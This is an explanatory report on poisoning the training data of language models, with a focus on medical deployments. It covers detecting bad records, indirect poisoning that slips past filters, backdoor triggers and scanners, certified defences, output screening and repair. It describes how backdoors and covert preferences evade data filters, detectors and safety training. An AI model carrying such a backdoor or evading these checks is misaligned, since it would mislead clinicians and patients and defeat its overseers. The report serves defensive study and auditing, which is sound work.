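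| Financial reasoning | 28% / 57% | 85% / 44% |

In the paper, GPT-4o found more of the errors than people did in every category, but most of its flags were false alarms, so its overall F1 score was lower (48%, against 64% for people). This makes the model useful for reading everything first if experts then check what it flags.

GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it had also written the errors. F1 fell from 40% to 17% as document length rose from about 2,500 words to 50,000. These models are old, and newer ones may well do better.

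Plausible false records that a reviewing model misses are a more serious problem than false alarms. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to separate harmful medical answers from sound ones, it accepted nearly all the harmful ones, which came with plausible reasons. A reviewing model can also miss an error in the records if it was trained on the same outdated guideline they were based on. Giving the model a current drug reference and having it check each dose against that, instead of asking whether the record looks harmful, would probably help.

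Developers of base models use classifiers that need less computing power to discard low-quality web pages. These may remove some poisoned text before training, but experiments that insert the text directly into a training set bypass them and so can't show how much. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) introduces a way to measure this by following injected text through web crawling, text extraction and filtering. The same approach could help show whether Poison Fountain's text reaches any model.

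### Rare records that look wrong

Range rules, confident learning and spectral signatures all flag unusual records, so they can remove correct records of rare cases, such as an X-ray of a patient whose heart is on the right side of the chest.

False alarms are common even for ordinary material. Among the tobacco documents in the "presentation" category, 6.3% of labels were wrong or uncertain, but confident learning flagged 9.0%. About 70% of those flags were on labels the reviewers had accepted. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that, for most tools that check the boxes people draw around objects in images, a large share of the suspected errors were also false alarms.

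Suppose a hospital has 100,000 records, 100 of them for a rare disease, and automatically deletes the 2% flagged as most suspicious. If the rare-disease records are twenty times as likely to be flagged as the others, the hospital loses about 39 of them. The model then learns less about that disease, much as it would from AI-written notes that left the disease out.

Removing flagged data may still improve average accuracy. When Li, Fan and colleagues retrained their image models without the flagged pictures, test accuracy rose by 11.6 points on average, while removing the same number of pictures at random made little difference. But their dataset, CIFAR-10, has the same number of pictures in each class, so the result is weak evidence of how filtering affects rare diseases. A hospital can protect its rare cases by having an expert review flagged records before anyone deletes them, and by comparing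 the number of records for each diagnosis before and after filtering.

### Indirect poisoning

A search for false statements about a drug can work only if the data mentions the drug. In indirect poisoning, the training data influences what a model says about a target that never appears in it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) developed such an attack from subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, and to answer thousands of everyday requests briefly. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 search patterns for the target. They also had another language model read each answer three times, and deleted the answer if the model detected even the slightest favourable sentiment in any reading.

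The remaining answers were short and looked harmless, but models fine-tuned on them began to name the target when asked about their favourite things. The table shows how often this happened after training on 20,000 answers written by Gemma-3-12B. The same models never named the target after training on clean answers.

| Model trained on the answers | Named Reagan | Named Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
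| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

Llama and Qwen come from different model families than the teacher. Using a different base model usually weakens subliminal learning, but it was not a reliable protection here.

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that work on the data, including spectral signatures and activation clustering. In one, a language model rewrote every answer. In another, a model reviewed the data after being told the target and exactly how the attack worked. None of the 11 reliably removed the effect. Even a classifier the researchers trained on known examples of the poisoned answers correctly identified which of five datasets an answer came from only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

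The influence leaves a few visible traces. Some of the answers that the informed reviewer removed from the pro-British dataset contained British household words and terms of endearment. Each clue is weak, and most would be normal in a sound dataset, so a filter that judges answers one at a time has little evidence to use.

In most of the experiments, every training example was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. An employee who slipped 250 such records into 100,000 would probably achieve little. The danger is greater for a company that buys an entire fine-tuning set written by someone else's model. That company may learn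 more by checking where the data came from than by reading it.

Other indirect attacks are easier to catch. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a standard quality classifier rated all of the planted text as low quality, though the researchers had not tried to disguise it. Draganov and colleagues had some success detecting better-hidden attacks by questioning the finished model instead of searching its data, but this worked less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

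## Testing a trained model for damage

Checks on the training data miss some bad records, and a company that buys a finished model usually can't run those checks. It can still test the model itself by asking it questions or examining its weights.

### Why a good overall score proves little

Suppose a model answers 1,000 test questions, 10 of which concern a damaged topic. Before the damage it was right 80% of the time on every topic. Afterwards it gets four of those ten right instead of eight, and its overall score falls from 80% to 79.6%. The standard error of a score p on n questions is:

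standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 80% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.3 points, which is about three times the 0.4-point drop. A tester would need about 80,000 questions for each model to make that drop twice the standard error of the difference between two independent scores.

A separate test of 200 questions on the damaged topic would show the fall clearly, because the score would drop by 40 points and the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points.

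Splitting the original test by topic is less useful if each topic has only ten questions. If two equally good models each have an 80% chance of getting any question right, the second will get at least four fewer right than the first on about 2% of topics. In a test with 100 topics, about two would therefore look damaged by chance. A bad result on ten questions is a reason to write more questions on that topic.

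Even a test of 200 questions about one drug can miss a rare fault. A model that gives a dangerous answer to 1% of questions about the drug has a 13% chance of giving none in the test. Exam-style benchmarks have far fewer questions on any one drug, which helps to explain why poisoned medical models scored about as well on them as unpoisoned ones.

### Faults in the test itself

Developers often test a model on records they held back from training. If the clinic had held back a tenth of its 20,000 records, about six would mention methotrexate, and four of those would say "daily". A model that always answered "daily" would score four out of six and one that always answered correctly would score two, so repairing the model would lower its score, as the label-noise formula predicts.

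Public test sets contain wrong labels too. In the scanned tobacco documents that Larson and Leach reviewed, 11.8% of the test labels were wrong or uncertain. If all of those were wrong, a model that classified every page correctly would score 88.2%, and a model that had learned the labellers' mistakes could score higher.

Leaked test questions also raise scores. If a share l of the questions was in the training data, the model remembers all the answers to them, and its accuracy on new questions is a, then:

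measured accuracy = l + (1 − l)a

In the tobacco collection, 35.2% of the test pages had a copy or near-copy among the training pages. A model with a true accuracy of 80% that had memorised all of these duplicated pages would score 87%. Real models don't memorise everything, so the inflation would probably be smaller.

A leak can also hide damage, because a model may repeat the right answer to an exam question it has seen but give wrong advice when a patient asks about the same drug in other words. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that scores on medical licensing questions are now hard to interpret because leading models are close to the maximum and public exam material may have been in their training data. The editorial doesn't measure how much exam material has leaked. A company can get a rough idea by comparing a model's scores on old questions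 and on new ones of similar difficulty.

### Tests that can find the damage

New questions from independent experts avoid both faults. A pharmacist could write cases about methotrexate from a current drug reference, without looking at the clinic's notes. The cases should ask for written answers rather than offer multiple choices.

Testers should also ask about each subject in several ways, because a model's faults can depend on the wording. *Localize-and-Detect* reports tests on 108 models poisoned for the study to insert chosen content whenever they performed a particular task. The median attack success rate was 59% when instructions were worded as in the poisoned examples and 47% when they were reworded.

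Test results are more useful when broken down by topic and data source. An average across five hospitals can hide a fault that affects patients at only one of them, perhaps because of that hospital's export software. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* also recommends reporting results separately for different groups of patients. For high-risk uses such as dosing, it suggests a silent trial, in which the model runs on real cases but clinicians and patients don't see its answers.

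Running the same cases on the base model helps to locate a fault. If the base model outputs "weekly" and the fine-tuned one outputs "daily", the fine-tuning probably caused the error. If both output "daily", the fault may be inherited. But fine-tuning is supposed to change a model's answers, so a difference alone isn't a sign of damage. The base model may be worse, as Llama-2 70B was on Yang and colleagues' vaccination task.

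A company with several data suppliers can also retrain the model several times, leaving out one supplier's records each time. In this invented example, supplier B's records contain the methotrexate error.

| Training data | General questions correct, of 1,000 | Methotrexate questions correct, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | 800 | 80 |
| Without supplier A | 795 | 76 |
| Without supplier B | 797 | 158 |
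| Without supplier C | 803 | 85 |

Leaving out a supplier's data also removes good records, so the company should compare the resulting model with one trained after removing the same number of records at random. It should also repeat each run with different random seeds, because Pallakonda and colleagues got very different results from the same data by chance alone.

To find which supplier's data caused an error, a company can retrain the model without each supplier's data in turn. With 16 suppliers, this takes 16 extra versions of the model. If only one supplier is at fault, the company can instead leave out half of the possible sources at a time, which finds it in four rounds. Both methods can fail if two suppliers have the same error, perhaps because they use the same software, since the model can still learn it from one supplier's data when the other's is left out. Neither method will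 reveal a backdoor unless the test questions happen to contain the trigger.

A firm that fine-tunes a model through a vendor's interface can make this comparison without access to the weights by paying for more training runs.

### What access an inspection needs

The tests above work best when someone already suspects damage in a particular topic. Other methods can search for damage without that starting point, but some of them need more access to the model than a vendor's interface provides.

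| Method | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Comparing answers with the base model's across many tasks | Queries to both models, and the probabilities of the likeliest tokens |
| Rewording the questions | Queries |
| Measuring the LoRA weights | The LoRA weights, and those of a comparable sound model |
| Searching for a trigger | Usually the model files |
| Comparing internal activity with a reference model's | The files of both models, and the means to train one of them |

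### Comparing a model with its base across many tasks

*Localize-and-Detect*, published in October 2026, describes a method for detecting poisoning that affects one whole task and has no trigger. Its three researchers tested the method on PoisonForge, Sun and colleagues' benchmark of such attacks, which all three had also worked on.

The auditor starts with a list of tasks on which the model might be poisoned. The study's list had 141 tasks, with up to 30 prompts each. For every prompt, the base model writes up to 64 tokens of an answer. The program then gives the prompt and this answer to both the base model and the fine-tuned model, and records the probabilities each assigns to the next token at every position. Because both models read the same text, any difference between the probabilities comes from the fine-tuning.

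The program measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the two models' lists of probabilities, and m is their average, then:

divergence = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

Suppose only two words are possible. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives each 0.5. The averages are 0.7 and 0.3, and the divergence is about 0.10. It would be 0 if the models gave the same probabilities and about 0.69 if each gave a different word a probability of 1. The program averages the divergence over all positions and prompts for each task, then keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

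Fine-tuning on clean data also changes these probabilities, so the program then examines the models' answers. It collects 90 answers from each model on each of the three tasks and looks for strings of one to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the base model's. Each string must also contain a significant word that is absent from the prompt and from all of the base model's answers. If such a string appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers, the program reports that model as poisoned and names the task.

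The main test used 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers.

| Models tested | Result |
|---|---|
| 53 Llama models with a successful attack | Right task named for 45 |
| 55 Llama models with a weaker attack | Right task named for 11 |
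| 108 poisoned Qwen models | Right task named for 61 |
| 30 clean models | 1 flagged |
| 48 more clean models, each trained on a different task | 1 or 2 flagged, depending on the random seed |

Most of the false alarms came from harmless habits. One clean model kept writing "make sure" when it summarised conversations, and another used "record" in nearly every answer on the task it had learned.

If poisoned models are rare, most flags can be wrong even when the false alarm rate is low. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have been successfully attacked, and the detection and false alarm rates are the same as for the 53 successful attacks and the 30 clean models. The method would flag eight or nine of the poisoned models and about 33 of the clean ones, so only about one flag in five would be correct. The false alarm rate is also uncertain, because one false alarm among 30 clean models is compatible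 with a true rate above 10%.

The detection rate for successful attacks is higher than it might be elsewhere, because the researchers used the same 60% cut-off to define a successful attack and to detect one. If an attack planted one fixed word that the base model never used, and the word appeared often enough for the attack to count as successful, the second stage was bound to find it once it had the right task. The method does worse against content that varies, and it missed an attack that rotated among five names for the same thing. It also missed two attacks that planted the word "Birds" in poems, where the base model already used it.

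The method also depends on the list of tasks including the poisoned one. When the researchers removed that task, the method classified 100 of the 108 models as clean. Checking every task on the list instead of the three-task shortlist produced too many false positives, flagging 21 of the 30 clean models.

Varied training data can keep the poisoned task off the shortlist. Among 12 poisoned models, the method identified the right task for eight when the clean data covered 20 tasks from the list, but for at most two when it covered 40 or 100. Using a shortlist of ten tasks brought the number back to eight but took more than three times as much computing.

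This approach suits firms without access to the weights. The first stage worked about as well with only the five most likely tokens' probabilities, which many vendors' interfaces provide, as with the full list. The firm does need access to the base model, and the interface must give probabilities for text that the other model wrote. Two methods that use the weights to compare the fine-tuned and base models' internal activity put the poisoned task among the top three for only 25 and 29 of the 108 models, compared with 73 for the token probabilities.

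The audit would probably miss the clinic's methotrexate error. The base model would use "daily" for other drugs, so the program would discard it as ordinary vocabulary. Medical misinformation can also make the same false claim in many ways. The audit is better at finding planted names and phrases, such as the name of a product that a poisoned model keeps recommending.

### Larger LoRA weights

Yang and colleagues looked for signs of harmful training in the LoRA matrices. They compared three versions of Llama-3.3 70B, fine-tuned on data in which none, half or all of the answers were harmful. They used a measure based on the largest absolute weight in each matrix. The values tended to be higher in the models trained on a higher proportion of harmful answers, and the difference was clearer in the B matrices than in the A matrices.

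Training on harmful advice can push a model's weights further than training on sound advice, because a base model trained to give sound advice predicts harmful advice poorly. But other things also make the weights larger, such as a higher learning rate or more training steps, so large weights don't necessarily mean that the data was bad.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that without a baseline, nobody can tell whether a model's weights are unusually large. The best baseline would be a model trained from the same base, with the same settings and amount of data, but on sound answers. A buyer is unlikely to have one. The experiment used only very high shares of harmful answers, so it doesn't show whether forty bad records among 20,000 would have a visible effect.

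A firm can use this method if it trains an open model itself or receives the LoRA files, but not if it fine-tunes a model through an interface that hides the weights.

### Rewording the questions

Yang and colleagues also tested a method that requires only ordinary queries to the model. They had GPT-4o paraphrase the prompts given to the poisoned models. In models fine-tuned on harmful answers, this lowered the average attack success rate by about 43 percentage points for GPT-4o and about 17 points for Llama-3.3 70B. It also lowered the success rate of malicious prompts by 33 and 6 points, respectively. They suggest that GPT-4o may have benefited more because it had written the paraphrases.

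To test a model for damage, a firm could ask each question in its original form and in several paraphrases, then look for answers that change. It would also need to know how often an undamaged model's answers change, since some variation is normal.

The attacker can defeat the test by varying the wording of the training prompts. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful answers to paraphrased prompts, rewording the test prompts lowered the attack's success rate by only 10 points for GPT-4o and slightly raised it for Llama. In the original attack, every training example for a task used the same instruction, so the models probably learned to link the harmful behaviour partly to that wording.

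Accidental errors are likely to go undetected for the same reason. The clinic's notes describe many patients in different words, so a model trained on them would probably answer "daily" however a doctor phrased the question. Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence that a model is sound.

### Searching for triggers

Other methods try to recover an unknown trigger from the finished model. This is easiest with a classifier, because it has only a few possible outputs. For each category c, a program searches for a short string t that makes the model choose c when the string is added to ordinary inputs x:

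find t that minimises the average of −log p(c | x + t)

If a short string moves almost every input into the same category, the model probably has a backdoor.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested two backdoor-detection programs on 140 models that classified the sentiment of a text, half of them backdoored. The programs caught 81% and 69% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4% and 17% of the clean ones. A third program, which looked for unusual patterns in the weights, caught 69% with no false alarms. But detection often got much worse when the researchers changed how they trained the backdoored models. In one experiment, the third program's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

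Searching for a trigger is harder in a model that writes free text. If its vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are about 33 trillion possible three-token triggers, and the tester also doesn't know what output the attacker chose. Longer triggers are harder to find even in classification tests. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), several rival methods recovered a one-token trigger in some settings but did worse on a three-token trigger.

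A Microsoft scanner narrows the search for triggers by using the model's memory of its training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 combinations of text-generation settings. It then collects fragments that recur in the output and treats them as possible triggers.

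Next, the scanner adds each candidate to ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a backdoor inside the model. One sign involves attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input affects the rest. The tokens of a real trigger tend to interact mainly with one another, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. Another is a fall in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

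entropy = −Σ p log p

The entropy is about 2.3 when ten tokens are equally likely and falls to 0 when a trigger makes one token certain. The scanner also measures how much the candidate changes the model's output.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it will often set off the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. This varies between models, though. In Souly and colleagues' Llama model, a phrase similar to the trigger rarely set off the backdoor.

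According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, which varies from one request to the next.

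The scanner was less successful in tests by other researchers. *Localize-and-Detect* reports that the unmodified scanner flagged two of four models with triggers. It flagged none of 18 models with a poisoned task and no trigger, because there was nothing for it to reconstruct. The scanner assumes that the model learned its backdoor during fine-tuning, so its results may not apply to a backdoor inherited from pretraining.

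Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner needs the model files, so it can't examine a model available only through an interface. It also recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

A different approach compares the suspect model's internal activity with that of a reference model. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) start with a public model they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activity on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The method then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the models differ. Prompts related to the trigger should come near the top.

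The researchers tested this on eight backdoored models with 518 groups of prompts. They scored the top ten groups in each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the groups most relevant to the backdoor came first. The scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.80, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. These results may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. In their own test of a backdoored model, only 1 of 512 freely generated texts hinted at the backdoor, which suggests that a scanner relying on memorised examples could miss it.

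The output is a list of prompts for someone to investigate, and it doesn't establish whether the model is damaged. For a medical product, the list might be full of harmless clinical questions, because the reference model wouldn't learn from ordinary prompts what the suspect model had learned from sound medical records.

Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, can recognise a trigger when it appears in an input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work from 2024 in which a probe scored a randomly chosen input with the trigger higher than one without it more than 99% of the time (an AUROC above 99%), even though its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. A probe can't find a trigger that is missing from the test inputs, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to testing it beforehand.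 It also needs access to the model's internal activity.

Some researchers have tried to find backdoors without access to a model's weights. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes a test of BAIT, a scanner that tries to reconstruct the output an attacker planted. The test included three closed models that the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's interface, the newest being a version of GPT-3.5-turbo. A firm that uses a more recent closed model could ask the vendor to scan it, since the vendor has the weights.

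## Limiting the damage

Some bad records will get past every check, so a company also needs ways to limit the harm they do. The first of these apply before training, to the people and programs that can change the data.

### Controlling who can change the data

The most detailed official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends digitally signing every version of a dataset. The signer's software computes a hash of the data and combines it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who signed the data and that it hasn't changed since. Anyone who later edits the data signs their own revision. Any lasting change, even cropping an image, should create a new entry.

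NSA also recommends an append-only log, which lets people add entries but not alter old ones. A common way to build one is to include the hash of each entry in the next:

entry hash = hash(previous entry's hash + description of the change)

If someone secretly edits an old entry, its hash changes and the later entries no longer match. The developer checks the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the developer stops the run and audits the whole database.

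Signatures would not have prevented the clinic's methotrexate error, because the export program would have signed the wrong records along with the right ones. But investigators could use the log to trace all forty wrong records to the same export, and start with that batch instead of 20,000 records.

An employee with permission to edit records can also sign a false one. The signature identifies the employee afterwards, but a second person could stop the change by checking it against the original source before approving it. Staff don't have time to do this for every consultation note, so a clinic could require the second check only for bulk imports, changes to old records and entries about dangerous drugs.

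Goh and colleagues divide the work similarly. In their scheme, the vendor documents where the training data came from, the hospital's IT security team verifies that record and the tests for backdoors, and a clinical committee oversees the medical evaluation. Goh and colleagues advise hospitals to escalate a failed check instead of simply rejecting the model, since a model that passes the earlier checks and then fails one may be a sign of a sophisticated attack.

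Companies should also store each supplier's records separately, so that one supplier can't alter another's and the company can remove one supplier's data without affecting the rest. The NSA advises buyers to consider asking suppliers of datasets and base models to formally certify that their products contain no known compromised data. This certificate has limited value because it covers only what the supplier knows about, so a supplier that hadn't noticed a faulty export could sign it in good faith.

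Another useful control is to hold new records and ratings for a few weeks before training on them, which gives the vendor's staff time to notice a sudden flood of similar entries. NIST lists three real targets of poisoning: Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, Gmail's spam filter, and VirusTotal, a service that identifies malware. All three kept learning from material that strangers sent them, and Tay went wrong in less than 24 hours.

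### Limiting the influence of each record

If only a few examples are poisoned, the NSA suggests adding good data to outnumber them. This can weaken a planted falsehood, but Souly and colleagues' results suggest that it protects poorly against a backdoor.

Partitioned training offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Levine and Feizi (2020) developed it in *Deep Partition Aggregation* for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. The developer divides the training records into, say, 50 parts and trains a separate model on each. A fixed rule assigns each record to a part based on its own content, so adding a record doesn't move any of the others. All 50 models answer each question, and the most common answer becomes the final one.

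Suppose 40 models answer "weekly" and 10 answer "daily". An added record enters only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Each changed vote narrows the lead of 30 by two, because "weekly" loses a vote and "daily" gains one. After 14 poisoned records the result is at worst 26 to 24, and "weekly" still wins. A fifteenth could produce a tie, which the tie-breaking rule might settle in favour of "daily". If n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the two leading answers, then:

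poisoned records tolerated = (n₁ − n₂ − 1)/2, rounded down

The guarantee holds whatever an attacker writes, but altering an existing record counts as two changes, because the original disappears from one part and the altered version may land in another. The same vote therefore tolerates only seven altered records.

The guarantee also covers backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this assumes the trigger has no effect on models trained without poisoned data.

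Levine and Feizi tested the method on three collections of images. They also developed a version for attackers who can change only the labels. In this version, every model is trained on all the images but is given the labels for just one part. The table shows how many changes the vote was guaranteed to withstand for at least half of the test images.

| Images | Added or removed images | Changed labels |
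|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Over 500 | Over 600 |
| German traffic signs | 20 | 176 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 9 | Over 300 |

The digits probably did best because they are easy to recognise. Models can learn them from a small part of the data and still agree with one another.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model is trained on only a fraction of the records. In the label experiment on digits, accuracy was a little over 93%, whereas ordinary classifiers exceed 99% on the same images. Each answer also requires running 50 models instead of one.

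Partitioning protects rare subjects least. If the clinic split its 20,000 records into 50 parts, each model would train on 400 records, with about one mention of methotrexate on average. About 15 of the models would have none in their data. The forty bad records, scattered at random, would reach about 28 of the 50 models, more than half, so partitioning could not guarantee the right answer.

Fourteen records is also far fewer than the 100 to 500 that Abtahi and colleagues give as the typical range in experiments. To guarantee an answer against 250 added records with the same 80–20 split in the vote, a developer would need 835 models. With 20,000 records, each model would learn from only about 24. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) describes a later variant that trains the models on overlapping combinations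 of smaller parts of the data. It increased the share of test images with a guarantee by at most 3 to 5 percentage points on three image collections, without lowering accuracy. That improvement is far too small to close the gap between 14 records and the hundreds used in experiments.

The guarantee describes the worst case, so an attack with more than 14 records may still fail. If 250 poisoned records are spread evenly over 50 parts, each model trains on five of them. Souly and colleagues needed at least 50 to plant a reliable backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo at ordinary settings. If every model needed that many, an attacker would have to place 1,300 records to control 26 votes. This estimate needs testing, because the threshold could be lower for models trained on so little data, and an attacker who knew the assignment rule could aim records at chosen parts.

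A company could also divide the data by supplier. If five models were each trained on a different hospital's data and voted 4 to 1, one corrupted hospital could not reverse the result, however many records it had altered. The same formula applies, but it counts suppliers instead of records. This would suit a company with several large suppliers better than one with many small ones.

Voting works best for short answers. Two language models rarely write the same paragraph, so a vendor would need to extract a decision from each output, such as "daily" or "weekly", and use the most common one. Models built from the same base model can also share any fault it contains.

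Differential privacy, a technique for hiding individual records, limits influence in another way. The developer restricts how far each record can move the weights and adds random noise. A parameter ε controls the strength. If a bad outcome has probability p without an attack, then after an attacker changes k records:

probability of the bad outcome ≤ e^(kε) × p

With ε = 0.1 and 14 changed records, a 1% risk can rise to at most about 4%. With 250, the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Smaller values of ε need more noise, which usually lowers accuracy. Large values are common in practice. NIST gives the example of the 2020 US census, which used 19.61. NIST also cites an impossibility result for defences against poisoning of a subpopulation, such as all the patients who take one drug.

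### Screening the answers

A company can check each answer before a user sees it. The company doesn't need to know a backdoor's trigger to do this, because the check examines only what the model wrote. Alber and colleagues built such a check for medical text in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*.

Their check uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples such as "aspirin – may treat – headache". They started with BIOS, a graph that a program had compiled from medical research articles and abstracts, and kept 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triples.

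In an invented example, a model writes that metoprolol is a good treatment for asthma, which the drug can worsen. GPT-4 first turns the sentence into a triple, "metoprolol – treats – asthma". A smaller language model, MedCPT, converts each part into a list of 768 numbers and finds the entries in the graph with the most similar lists. This allows "lung cancer" to match "lung carcinoma". If there is an exact match, the program ignores the looser ones.

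The program then looks in the graph for the matched triple, "metoprolol – may treat – asthma". If the triple is missing, the program treats the statement as false. Negative statements need an extra step because the graph contains few of them. For example, the program matches "Aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke" to the triple "aspirin – may treat – haemorrhagic stroke". The graph doesn't contain that triple, so the program would normally reject the statement. It detects the "not", reverses the result and accepts the statement.

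The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages. Its precision was 80.3%, which gives an F1 score of 85.7%. On single statements it caught only 81.3%. A harmful passage may contain several false statements, which gives the check more than one chance to catch it.

These scores make the check look more practical than it is, because most of the test passages were harmful. The supplement gives an accuracy of 78.1%, meaning that 21.9% of the verdicts were wrong. If h is the harmful share of the passages, the missed ones make up 0.081h and the false alarms 0.919h × (1/0.803 − 1), or about 0.2255h. Therefore:

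0.081h + 0.2255h = 0.219

This gives an h of about 71% and implies that the check flagged about 56% of the harmless passages. A program that flagged everything would have had an F1 score of about 83%.

Most answers in a product are harmless. If 10 of every 1,000 were harmful and the same rates applied, the check would catch about nine of them but also flag about 560 harmless ones, and doctors would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

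Many of these false alarms probably come from true facts that the graph lacks. GPT-4 can also make mistakes when it extracts facts from an answer, but the matching itself works well. In one test, Alber and colleagues gave the program triples taken directly from the graph, along with scrambled versions, and it flagged none of the true ones and caught 98.8% of the false ones. The choice of graph also matters. UMLS, a large medical vocabulary, contained only about 11% of the true relationships in the test.

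The check would probably also miss the clinic's error. The supplement names relations such as "may treat", "may cause" and "contraindication", but none for how often a patient should take a drug. The graph could support "methotrexate – may treat – rheumatoid arthritis" whether the dose in the answer was weekly or daily. A short table of safe doses, kept by pharmacists, would catch this mistake with far fewer false alarms.

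Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing models instead of consulting a database. A hospital would run its current model alongside older versions or other vendors' models, and clinicians would review the cases where they disagreed. This could reveal faults that nobody had thought to write a rule for, but it would miss an error that the other models had also learned. Abtahi and colleagues describe the proposal as unvalidated and have not assessed its cost or whether it is feasible in a clinic.

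### Repairing a damaged model

The fastest repair is to roll back to a version trained before the bad data arrived. Given the long detection times that Abtahi and colleagues estimate, vendors should keep old models, with their data and settings, for years. If no such version exists, a developer who used LoRA can go back to the base model, but this also removes everything useful the model learned in fine-tuning.

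Retraining from the base model without the bad records is the most thorough repair, provided that the team finds all of them. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that the new model otherwise learns the same backdoor from the poisoned records that remain. If a saboteur planted 500 records and the team found 300, the remaining 200 would still exceed the 50 to 90 that were enough in the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments. After suspected sabotage, removing everything from the suspect source is therefore safer than deleting only the records that look wrong.

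Further training on clean data is less reliable. Goh and colleagues cite research by Anthropic in which backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, training on human feedback, and training on hostile inputs. Training on examples that directly contradict the fault helps more, but only once the team knows what the fault is.

For an ordinary falsehood, deleting bad records is also easier than outnumbering them. If the clinic's forty bad records stayed in the data, it would take 3,960 correct ones to reduce the chance of a wrong answer to 1% in a model that fit the data as closely as possible.

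Alber and colleagues tested two simpler remedies on a model whose training data contained 0.001% false articles. In one test, they began each prompt with an instruction to follow the best medical evidence. In the other, they supplied a relevant abstract from a collection of 23 million. Neither remedy significantly reduced harmful answers. According to the supplement, these models had not learned to follow instructions or make good use of supplied documents, so the results may differ for a commercial assistant.

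Unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular records without retraining the whole model. As *Delta-Influence* (2024) explains, the ideal result is a model equivalent to one trained without those records. Researchers first developed unlearning for privacy laws that let people ask a company to erase their data. A company handling such a request knows exactly which records to remove, but after poisoning it may know only some of the bad ones.

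For this harder case, Schoepf and Foster adapted SSD, a technique that shrinks the weights most closely tied to the unwanted records. Their version lowered the model's accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for SSD.

*MUBox* (2025) compared several unlearning methods on image classifiers trained with 2,500 or 5,000 wrong labels (5% or 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set). One method, PGU, preserved the model's accuracy with 2,500 wrong labels but not with 5,000. Success also varied with the type of attack, even though the tests assumed the owner had already identified the poisoned data. Removing a false medical belief from a language model may be harder than correcting a classifier, because a language model can express the belief in many ways. For now, unlearning is better suited to a temporary repair than to a final one.

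Yang and colleagues tried to weaken harmful behaviour by shrinking the LoRA weights. They replaced each weight x with:

x × (1 − αe^(−x))

Tests on a harmful version of Llama-3.3 70B used values of α between 0.002 and 0.016. In the best result, the attack success rate for unnecessary X-rays fell only from 100% to 72%. The method was less effective on tasks where the attack was stronger.

The size of the improvement is also puzzling, because LoRA weights are usually close to zero and the formula reduces each such weight by less than 2%. Another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result. Yang and colleagues chose the scale by comparing against a model trained on sound answers, and a company that already has such a model can use that model instead.

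### From first complaint to restored model

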